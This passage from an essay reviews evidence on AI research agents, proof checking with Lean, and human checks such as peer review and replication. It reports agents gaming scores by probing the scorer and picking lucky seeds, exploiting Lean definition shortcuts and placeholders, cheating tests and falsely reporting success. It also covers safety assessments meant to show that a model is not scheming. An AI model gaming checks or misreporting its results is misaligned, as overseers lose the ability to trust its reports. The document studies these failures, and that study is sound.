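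They ran 900 dialogues with each of three pairs of models. DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open reasoning model with 70 billion parameters, improved from an average of 67.3 to 80.7 when another copy of it acted as critic. A version with 8 billion parameters gained almost exactly the same amount with the same 70-billion-parameter critic, ending at 76.6. So the actor did not need a stronger critic to improve. In the third pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked with a stronger critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only in this pair did the style of feedback clearly matter, and Haiku scored higher on average with gentler feedback than with harsh feedback.

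However, every critic could see the reference solution, though critics were told not to reveal it. Even a critic of equal ability therefore knew much more than the actor. Niarchos and colleagues compare the arrangement to supervised tutoring. This setup provides little evidence about whether a critic without the answer would notice the mistakes.

The string theory problem gives stronger support to the ability view, because the actors often couldn't produce a correct derivation even with help from a critic that had one. The smaller and larger DeepSeek actors both tended to get stuck at about 63 points, so size alone did not remove the obstacle. After that point, more criticism brought no improvement on average. The measurements also depended on the judge, since Haiku solved this problem in 31% of runs according to one judge and in about 1% according to another.

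### Better models and simpler procedures

Gusev and Bernal Neira's experience suggests that better models can matter more than better protocols. In early 2026 they began building tools for research with AI, and went through several generations. A person directed the work, pointed the agents to the literature and checked each result before the agents went on. None of the tools got far enough for anyone to judge its results.

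They then tried a much simpler approach, in which they described a topic or a whole field, supplied papers and software, and told the agents to make correct, useful progress and not to stop. They contributed no scientific ideas. The agents had results within a day and produced material for 45 potential papers, including 22 complete drafts, within a few weeks. The subscriptions cost $800 a month.

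Gusev and Bernal Neira now think that the structure they had added mostly got in the way. Most of the output came from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, then among the newest models, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been public for almost two months. Gusev and Bernal Neira changed the procedure and, for most of the work, the models too, but they didn't test either change separately, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to the success.

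The simple procedure still required an agent with no memory of the work to review every result, and agents running one company's models checked work done with another's. In one project, the agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later agent found that their checking program had accepted invalid steps. After repairs and new runs, the number fell to 203. The episode is decent evidence against elaborate workflows that keep agents waiting for people, but not against having agents review one another.

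### Open questions graded by the people who had studied them

Most of these experiments used problems with a known answer or an automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had neither. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents that could not look up the findings. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' paper as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

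One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that works with tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit for experiments. They did nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, because the data was poorly chosen and the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

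The agents had received similar criticism while working. A separate reviewing agent saw only the finished paper, and across some fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections the human graders later made, for example that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both had given up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

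This suggests that review can identify a problem the members cannot fix, but it doesn't show that the reviewers had good judgement. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviews also mixed the most serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

A sample of two papers is very small, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which could have influenced the design and interpretation. A second run on the question about tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. Stronger models have come out since.

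### How defenders of protocols reply

A supporter of protocols can accept the arithmetic and still deny that *p* is a fixed property of a model. *p* is the chance that a model succeeds at a particular task with particular information, and a protocol can change both the task and the information. Splitting a long task into steps gives the model easier tasks. An agent that sees what eight others have tried may propose something it would not have thought of alone. The martingale theorem leaves out this sharing of ideas, because its agents learn only how many agents chose each answer.

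The shadow evaluations also tested only one set of rules. The agent that had written the rejected draft decided how to respond to the reviews, and the rules did not require it to start again. A different protocol might give the question to a new agent after three rejections. Gao and colleagues' system has a somewhat similar rule, which sends stalled agents back to discussion, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test anything like it.

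Gusev and Bernal Neira also discuss ScientistTwo, a Google research system. It does its coding and experiments with Claude Opus 4.8, the model that failed in the shadow evaluations, yet nine human reviewers judged 33 of its papers to be on a par with accepted conference papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that a reported limit applies to the combination of a model and the system around it. They note that this is not a controlled comparison, because ScientistTwo worked on problems that came with data and an automatic score, and its builders ran the evaluation.

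The reply is convincing about producing ideas but weaker about recognising good ones, because in both ScientistTwo and the system of Gao and colleagues a program measured whether a change had worked. Without such a score, the group has to rely on its members' judgement, which the shadow evaluations and the experiments on discussion give some reason to doubt. The same doubt applies to the judge of a debate.

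### Weaker models together against a stronger model alone

The most direct test would compare a group of weaker models under a good protocol with one stronger model working alone, on the same problems and with the same budget. Researchers rarely do this. Kim et al. and Gao et al. mainly compare teams with single agents running on the same models, which can show that a protocol helps but not that it can replace a more capable model.

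The clearest success for weaker models is still the Towers of Hanoi experiment. Copies of a small model outperformed leading reasoning models, but people had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps.

Two other experiments incidentally include a comparison of this kind. Choi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two sets of questions. On school mathematics, five voting copies of the small model scored 94.0% and the large model alone scored 75.7%. On choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the large model scored higher, 86.2% to 80.3%. The mathematics result looks suspicious, because even one copy of the small model scored 87.1%. Something other than mathematical ability, such as the format of its answers, may have held the large model back.

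In the physics experiment, the 8-billion-parameter actor finished with an average score of 76.6, higher than the 70-billion-parameter model's first-attempt average of 67.3. But the smaller model's critic was the 70-billion model itself, which had access to the solution. Neither comparison used equal budgets, and all three involved problems whose answers the experimenters already knew.

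## The case that research is only as trustworthy as its outside checks

Experimenters can measure how often a group of models is right only when they already know the answers, which they don't for open research questions. Nine reviewing agents might all approve a paper because they missed the same flaw, so their agreement doesn't show that the paper is correct. A stronger model would probably be right more often, but readers still couldn't tell from its answer whether it was right in a particular case. People who think trust comes only from outside checks conclude that neither better protocols nor better models are enough unless something other than a model's opinion can reject the result.

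When right answers are rare, a checker that passes even a small share of wrong ones can accept mostly mistakes. But if the checker never passes a wrong answer, every result it accepts is right, however weak the models that produced it. The models' ability then affects how many results pass, but not whether those results can be trusted.

People can reasonably test a protocol on problems with known answers and then rely on it for open problems, to the extent that the open problems resemble the test problems. But somebody has to judge the resemblance, and usually there is no outside check on that judgement.

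### From proof checkers to model opinion

Ding and colleagues rank the evidence behind automated research in eight tiers. Formal proof checkers are at the top, followed by program runs and laboratory measurements. Human judgement, weak signals and model opinion are at the bottom.

A proof checker ranks highest among outside checks because it tests every step of a proof against fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same proof. Running a program checks something narrower, such as whether code produces the right output on a set of tests. In FunSearch, a system that found new results in mathematics, a language model proposes programs and an evaluator runs and scores them. But someone has to write the evaluator, and it can be wrong. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's project, for example, the checking program accepted invalid steps.

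Laboratory measurements can show that a claim is false, though people still have to interpret the instruments. The team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, and critics later questioned how the lab had identified them. The weakest check is a model grading its own work or another model's. The 2023 paper on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, reported that GPT-4 as an evaluator could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones, though newer models may well do better.

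One project can depend on several tiers. The growth claim requires both a program's measurements and a judgement about which computing to count, so we can't be more confident in the saving than in that judgement.

Outside checks also depend on what a system's developers release, and most of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined had released code but not the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. Only nine reported any method for checking that a result was new. This figure is less certain because the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty than about released material.

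Nine of the systems ran in a closed loop, feeding results back into further work without a person involved. In seven of those, the loop only reran things mechanically. In another, the builders claimed it validated its results, but no outside check supported the claim. Only one included outside validation in the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

### Mathematics that a computer has checked

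Mathematics has the strongest check. In the proof assistant Lean, a person or a model writes a proof as code for a program to check. The checking program is deliberately small so that people can audit it. As Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, people then have to trust only the checker, not the model's reasoning.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers all lie on one line. The model generated more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%. Mathematicians condensed the argument, and the proof passed a check in Lean,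 a program that verifies formal proofs.

In September about 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model spent 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, some quantity in the solution can become infinite in finite time. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

OpenAI followed in October with 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model tried about 4,000 problems, so it got no result on more than nine in ten of them. That failure rate gives no reason to doubt the 42% of results that came with a complete Lean proof.

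The other results had not been formalised, so readers had to trust them in the usual way. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these results "could have issues". Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, writes that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proof and that a sign error led to their withdrawal. Only three were withdrawn, but most of the papers had probably had few careful readers by then.

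These results show how much a good check can do, but they don't show that limited models are enough, because all three came from unreleased models that were probably stronger than any the public could use. The Lean proofs that Gusev and Bernal Neira obtained with public models are less spectacular but better evidence on whether limited models are enough.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

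Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement matches the one in the paper. A definition may differ from the intended one, or a condition may be missing. A statement about every object of some kind can also be true but worthless because no such object exists. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a case from kinetic theory in which a class of functions contained only the zero function. Lean accepted the theorem, and a human reviewer noticed the problem.

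Models sometimes exploit this gap. In one group of research agents, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs for a different trick, inserting a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proof. Placeholders are easy to find because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses. A shortcut in a definition does not appear in that list, so someone has to read the definition to find it.

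A formal statement is usually much shorter than its proof. One paper in OpenAI's October release takes 199 pages to show that the zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's shared library. But when Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

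A preprint that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026 shows what a mismatch can look like. It proves that the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is exactly 9/4, although many researchers expected it to be 2. The exponent is the smallest power for which two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers can be multiplied in roughly *n*^ω steps. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the power to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371.

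The preprint's theorem covers methods that can divide as well as add, subtract and multiply, but the Lean statement leaves out division. The Lean proof therefore does not rule out a method with division that beats 9/4. Maier explains that this matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions does not change it over infinite number systems. The Lean proof also does not cover the preprint's bound for each table size, which is at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions.

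Torres (2026), writing in *No. 036* of a newsletter on AI in science, treats this gap as a small example of a wider failure to check and understand what AI produces. That seems a little harsh, since a known theorem closes most of the gap, though it took a reader who knew the theorem to notice this.

Outsiders can also rerun the machine check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding 592 modules of the Lean code and running them through two separately written checkers, both of which accepted them. The auditors also proved in Lean that the kind of circuit described in one of the key bounds exists, which guards against the bound being vacuously true, the problem in the kinetic theory case.

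A proof can pass Lean without anybody understanding it. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis exists only as Lean code. Torres reports that three mathematicians have proposed a public project to check it, simplify it and extract a version that people can read. Mathematicians can believe the theorem without that version, but they need it to use the ideas elsewhere.

### Safety assessments that no test can settle

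Most research has no checker like Lean. Bowkis and colleagues examine a case in which this could be disastrous, the plan to have each generation of AI agents help establish that the next one is safe. The agents would help produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy the model, and it joins the work on its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not themselves scheming.

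The argument begins with fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real model. Some fuzzy tasks cause no trouble, since people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. The worrying tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They also occur within work that seems well defined. For example, an agent that searches automatically for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

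The next premise is that the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers tend to miss, because developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Hypothetically, if half of an agent's errors are obvious and reviewers catch 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and reviewers catch 10%, then reviewers catch half of all errors. If training removes the errors they catch, nine in ten of those left are subtle, and the same reviewers now catch only 18%. The work has improved, but the reviewers' approval is a much worse guide to what is still wrong.

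Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. They also cite developers' own figures on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many errors like these fairly easily, so the concern is about later agents working on tasks that are harder to check.

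Even if every paper is sound, someone has to combine the evidence. Papers may share an assumption, agents may share weights and training data, and human reviewers may share biases. Treating such evidence as independent gives far too much confidence, as with the ten papers that all rest on one unproven assumption. Checking pairs of papers for links is not enough to prevent this. Suppose that either exactly one of three papers is misleading or all three are, and that these four possibilities are equally likely. Each paper then has a 50% chance of being misleading, and any two look independent. But the chance that all three are misleading is one in four, twice what it would be if they were independent.

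In mathematics, a reader can at least see exactly where one result depends on another. For example, the October release includes a 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem that relies on two other new results from the same release. But in a safety assessment, the papers may share an assumption that nobody has noticed.

The last premise is that nobody can safely learn from failure. Later work might not expose a wrong safety assessment before the model does harm, so the research would have to be right the first time.

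Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current protocols can solve this. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into steps that follow logically from one another, whereas a safety assessment combines estimates that are uncertain and related. Splitting up the work still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues propose better training for fuzzy work, but the same premises make it hard to confirm that the training worked.

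The argument is convincing about what could go wrong but gives little indication of how often it would. It also depends heavily on the last premise, which most research doesn't satisfy. For example, a false claim about how to train language models efficiently will probably fail when someone tries to use it, wasting some computing time.

### Agents on safety problems with a score

Agents have done well on the parts of safety research that a program can score. Wen and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weak one. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

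(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score).

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to game the score that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Some agents worked out the correct answers to the items they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose or fell. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. An outside check can therefore lose its value when the models being checked can query it repeatedly.

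Wen and colleagues tested two of the ideas on new data. One worked for both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only for mathematics. When they tried a leading idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they set up that test poorly, so the result is not strong evidence that the idea fails at scale.

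In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner made it harder for AI agents to game their scores. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained small open models to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks whose test questions the agents never saw. It combined the scores with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. For every failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents did not know about.

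The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced people, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is not very fair, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

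The checks also had limits. The best methods reduced the models' ability to follow instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They still passed the capability check because it had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. One of the main tests of whether the improvements carried over was an audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the conversations and graded them, so that evidence is partly model opinion. Chen and colleagues used a similar audit when Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

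### Models as judges of research proposals

Models have done much worse when they had to judge safety research without a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers which of two research proposals they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and the benchmark kept only the 92 pairs for which they reported strong confidence in the label. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

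Guessing would score 50% on average, and with 92 pairs chance typically shifts that score by about five points, so 60% is only modest evidence of any skill.

A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a proper chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used very few tokens and could not search the web. A deeper problem is that the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, and nobody ran the proposed projects to see which turned out better. Where a model and the researchers disagree, the model could occasionally be right. The low scores therefore show that models do not share experts' judgement, which is a reason not to let them replace it, but not whose judgement is better.

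The two kinds of result are consistent. The agents of Chen and colleagues could try about 150 ideas and use the scores to choose among them, so they did not need to know in advance which ideas were good. Wen and colleagues even suggest that research taste may be less important than trying a diverse set of ideas, if only the final results matter. This approach works only where trying an idea takes few resources and there is a way to score the outcome.

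### Whether measurable progress can improve the other checks

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, offered a more hopeful view in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He distinguishes between ideas that are hard to think of and ideas that are hard to check. Einstein's relativity was hard to think of, but physicists could test it with experiments and mathematics. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is like this, and that people have evaluated such work fairly well in other sciences. The rest is harder to check because it is closer to philosophy or to forecasting the distant future, where neither experiments nor proofs help much.

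He argues that automating the measurable part can improve checks on the rest. Agents could develop better tools for inspecting what happens inside a model, or better ways for a weak supervisor to oversee a stronger system. Researchers can test an oversight method on questions that experts can answer but the supervisor can't, then use it on questions that nobody can answer yet. Wen and colleagues have a similar hope, since a general solution to their problem would help people train models for work that no program can score.

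It is hard to show that a method is general, because one that works on every question with a known answer may still fail on the others. Deciding whether it will is one of the fuzzy judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues. People can usually check a model's claim that an argument overlooks a particular point, but if the model says that the argument overlooks nothing, they have nothing specific to check.

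Still, the set of claims that people can check from outside is growing. Mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem with a computer's help in 1976, but a proof assistant did not check the whole proof until 2005. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than a decade and was completed in 2014. Formalizing the proof of the Navier-Stokes result took 17 hours, although people still had to read the formal statement and decide whether it was the right one.

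## How human science catches individual errors

Scientists built most of their knowledge without anything like a proof checker. They read one another's papers, rerun one another's analyses and repeat one another's experiments, and some now set the rules of a study before seeing its results. People who think good protocols are enough often point to this record, so it matters how much each check catches. Researchers have measured this for several checks, sometimes by planting errors.

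### Reading the paper

Peer review is the most common check. A journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few experts, who usually see only the paper. In the 1990s Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Among the 221 who responded, the median reviewer found two of the errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none (Smith, 1997, *Peer review*). Reviewers did no better when they had to sign their reports or when the researchers hid the authors' names from them.

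*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial, in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers received the same three papers. Each paper contained nine major planted errors and five minor ones. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. They most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, since someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. But reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer errors, so unreported errors can't explain most of the misses.

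Journals use several reviewers partly to make up for such gaps. If each of three reviewers had an independent 29% chance of catching each of the nine errors, together they would catch about 5.7. But some errors are much easier to spot than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each of three easy errors and an 8% chance of catching each of six hard ones. Each reviewer would still catch 2.58 errors on average, but three together would catch only about 4.2, because they would mostly find the same easy ones.

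Training reviewers has helped only a little. In the *BMJ* trial, trained reviewers found more major errors than the control group soon afterward, but the benefit was gone six months later, according to a summary from ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, which assembles evidence on health care, concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. Adding a reviewer with different skills may do more. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found that training had no measurable effect on the quality of reports, but that adding a statistical reviewer helped in two trials.

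Unlike a planted error, a decision to accept a paper often has no right answer. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS therefore sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees to see whether they would reach the same decision. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

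Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. Two committees that each accepted a share *a* of papers at random would disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them, or 35% at that year's acceptance rate, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The 23% figure counts 118 papers as agreements that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and excluding them raises it to nearly 27%.

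Most of this disagreement was probably not about errors. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee members the other committee's reviews, the members called the paper borderline in 48% of their responses. In some cases, however, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed. The conference accepted every paper that either committee wanted, except four in which the other committee had found a fatal flaw.

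Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score from 2014 as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The shared quality had a variance of 1.28 and the individual opinion 1.27, so about half of the variation was subjective after correcting for harshness. Scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones, which suggests that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Cortes and Lawrence also warn that consistency would not prove correctness, since two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree perfectly.

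The noise does not seem limited to those two years. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses public ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend. The method somewhat overstated agreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment. Conference decisions are therefore a rough standard for judging any reviewer, including the AI reviewer that Zhang and colleagues compared with ICLR.

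### Rerunning the analysis

A reviewer who sees only the manuscript has to trust its numbers. If the authors have shared their data and code, other researchers can check whether these produce the published results. SCORE, a US-funded programme with 865 researchers, studied social and behavioural research published from 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data was available for only 24% of 600 papers. The researchers tried to reproduce 143 papers. They matched the published result at least approximately for 74% and precisely for 54%. For papers whose authors had shared both data and code, the figures were 91% and 77%.

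Even when rerunning the code reproduces a paper's results exactly, the code may be wrong. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), an audit led by the economist Abel Brodeur, covered 110 articles from leading journals that required authors to share their data and code. The auditors could reproduce about 85% of the results. Yet three World Bank researchers, Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, point out in *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?* (2026) that 26 of the articles contained substantive coding errors. Some of the code counted observations twice or misrecorded who had received a treatment, and some ran a different statistical model from the one in the paper.

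Even if every article that failed to reproduce had a coding error, that would account for only about 16 of the 26, so at least nine or so must have been in articles whose published numbers were reproduced. This is expected, because code that counts people twice will do so every time it runs. Rerunning the code catches missing files, wrong software versions and numbers copied incorrectly into the paper. To catch a mistake in the code itself, somebody has to read it and compare it with the data and the paper's claims.

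Singh and colleagues describe coding errors that are easy to overlook and produce no error message. One command for combining two datasets will run even when several people share an identification number, but it can match the wrong records. In another case, a comment in the code describes a margin of error that allows for similarities between people in the same village, but the code calculates something else.

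Brodeur's auditors could open the code, and they had far more time than ordinary reviewers do. Teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article, although this varied greatly, while reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial took just under two hours. Skill seems to have mattered too, since teams with more coding experience tended to find that fewer results held up. Experienced teams were less likely to have picked an article because they doubted it, so their choice of articles probably doesn't explain the difference. This gives some support to the view that members' ability limits what a group can do.

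The auditors also tested robustness, which is whether a result holds up under other reasonable analyses of the same data. Of the statistically significant estimates, 72% remained significant and in the same direction. SCORE gave each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the analyses but found nearly the same effect size in only 34%. An analytical choice that changes the result may still be defensible, so this check often exposes overconfidence where no one has made a mistake.

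### Repeating the study

Replication can show whether a result was a fluke of the original data, which no amount of further work on that data can do. It tests the result on newly collected data or on existing data that the first researchers did not have.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported replications of 100 psychology studies. Almost all the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The 39% reported by The New York Times (2026) is the share of replications that the replicating teams judged successful. In 2016 Colin Camerer and colleagues replicated 18 laboratory experiments in economics and found a significant effect in the original direction for 11 of them, or 61%. With so few experiments, much of the difference from psychology could be due to chance. In cancer biology, according to The New York Times, fewer than half of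 the results from 50 experiments replicated successfully.

The largest recent set of replications comes from SCORE. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) tested claims from 164 papers. With each paper weighted equally, 49.3% of the replications found a significant effect with the original pattern, about 40% found no significant effect, and nearly 10% found a significant effect with an opposing pattern. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the median effect size was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

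The replication rate depends heavily on the criterion for success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself.

A failed replication doesn't always mean that the original claim was false. Most of the SCORE replications were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect as big as the one first reported. But when journals prefer striking results, reported effects tend to be larger than the real ones, and a replication can miss a real but smaller effect. A study of about 330 people, for example, has a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 but only about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10. The replication team may also have changed something that mattered without realising it.

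Replication is therefore good at exposing flukes and exaggeration, but it doesn't identify what went wrong. And a second lab that uses the same misleading questionnaire, or counts computing in the same misleading way, may well get the same wrong answer.

### Setting the rules before the result is known

Researchers check their work throughout a study, but they may check harder when they dislike the results. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) tested this on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants first read about six real trials in which matching lessons to pupils' level had raised test scores. They then analysed data from an invented trial of the same kind.

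An accompanying guide explained that 99 stood for a missing test score in that data. Anyone who handled it correctly found an effect of about zero. In the first analysis, treating 99 as a real score led a random half of the applicants to see an apparent benefit from the programme and the other half to see an apparent harm. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to notice the mistake when it led to the unexpected result.

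The applicants wanted to pass a coding test and gained nothing from a positive effect, so expectation alone seems to have been enough. This kind of error is worse than random carelessness because the remaining errors tend to favor the expected result and don't cancel out. Ten researchers with the same expectation would tend to overlook the same mistakes.

Registered reports remove some of the opportunity for this. Researchers submit their question, method and planned analysis to a journal before they collect any data, so reviewers can ask for a better design while there is still time to change it. If the journal approves the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Researchers no longer need a positive result to get published, and readers can see whether they changed the analysis later.

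In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Each paper's first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. If half the hypotheses were true, and studies missed 20% of real effects and wrongly confirmed 5% of false hypotheses, only 42.5% of results would be positive (40% from true hypotheses and 2.5% from false ones). Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would have to detect 96% of real effects to produce that result, and few psychology studies of the period were large enough to do so.

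The comparison was not randomised. Many of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas. Still, a gap of 52 points is hard to explain by choice of topic alone. Registered reports probably reduce selective reporting a great deal, but the comparison doesn't show whether they contain fewer coding errors.

Adversarial collaboration addresses a different problem, which is that researchers design studies that favour their own theories. Researchers with opposing theories plan a study together and agree in advance what result would count against each side, often with a neutral colleague to settle disputes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea and used it on his own work. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth later found that it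 kept rising.

Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and published the result in 2023. As income rose, happiness levelled off only among the least happy people. The questions in the 2010 study had been too coarse to distinguish degrees of happiness among everyone else, so it had measured unhappiness. Neither side had noticed this while working alone.

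Adversarial collaborations don't always settle the dispute. In 2025 a large collaboration on two theories of consciousness published results that contradicted important predictions of both, and supporters of each theory continued to defend it. The evidence for adversarial collaboration consists mainly of cases like these, and I know of no figure for how many errors it catches.

Adversarial collaboration is a little like the debate game of Irving and colleagues, since both depend on an opponent with a reason to look for faults. But the collaborators choose a test and accept its result as evidence, while in a debate a judge has to decide which argument is better.

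### Betting on replications

Replicating every finding would take too much time and money, so it would help to know which ones are doubtful. In a prediction market on replication, people trade contracts that pay, say, a dollar if a finding replicates. A price of 70 cents means the traders give it roughly a 70% chance. In pooled data from several projects covering 103 findings, the markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly.

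SCORE tested two ways of having people predict whether findings would replicate. One was a set of markets, and the other, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim in a structured way. The Center for Open Science reports that the markets were right 78% of the time and the groups 76%. These figures use the best-performing measure for each method, which slightly overstates their accuracy. Since about half of the findings replicated, making the same guess every time would have been right about half the time.

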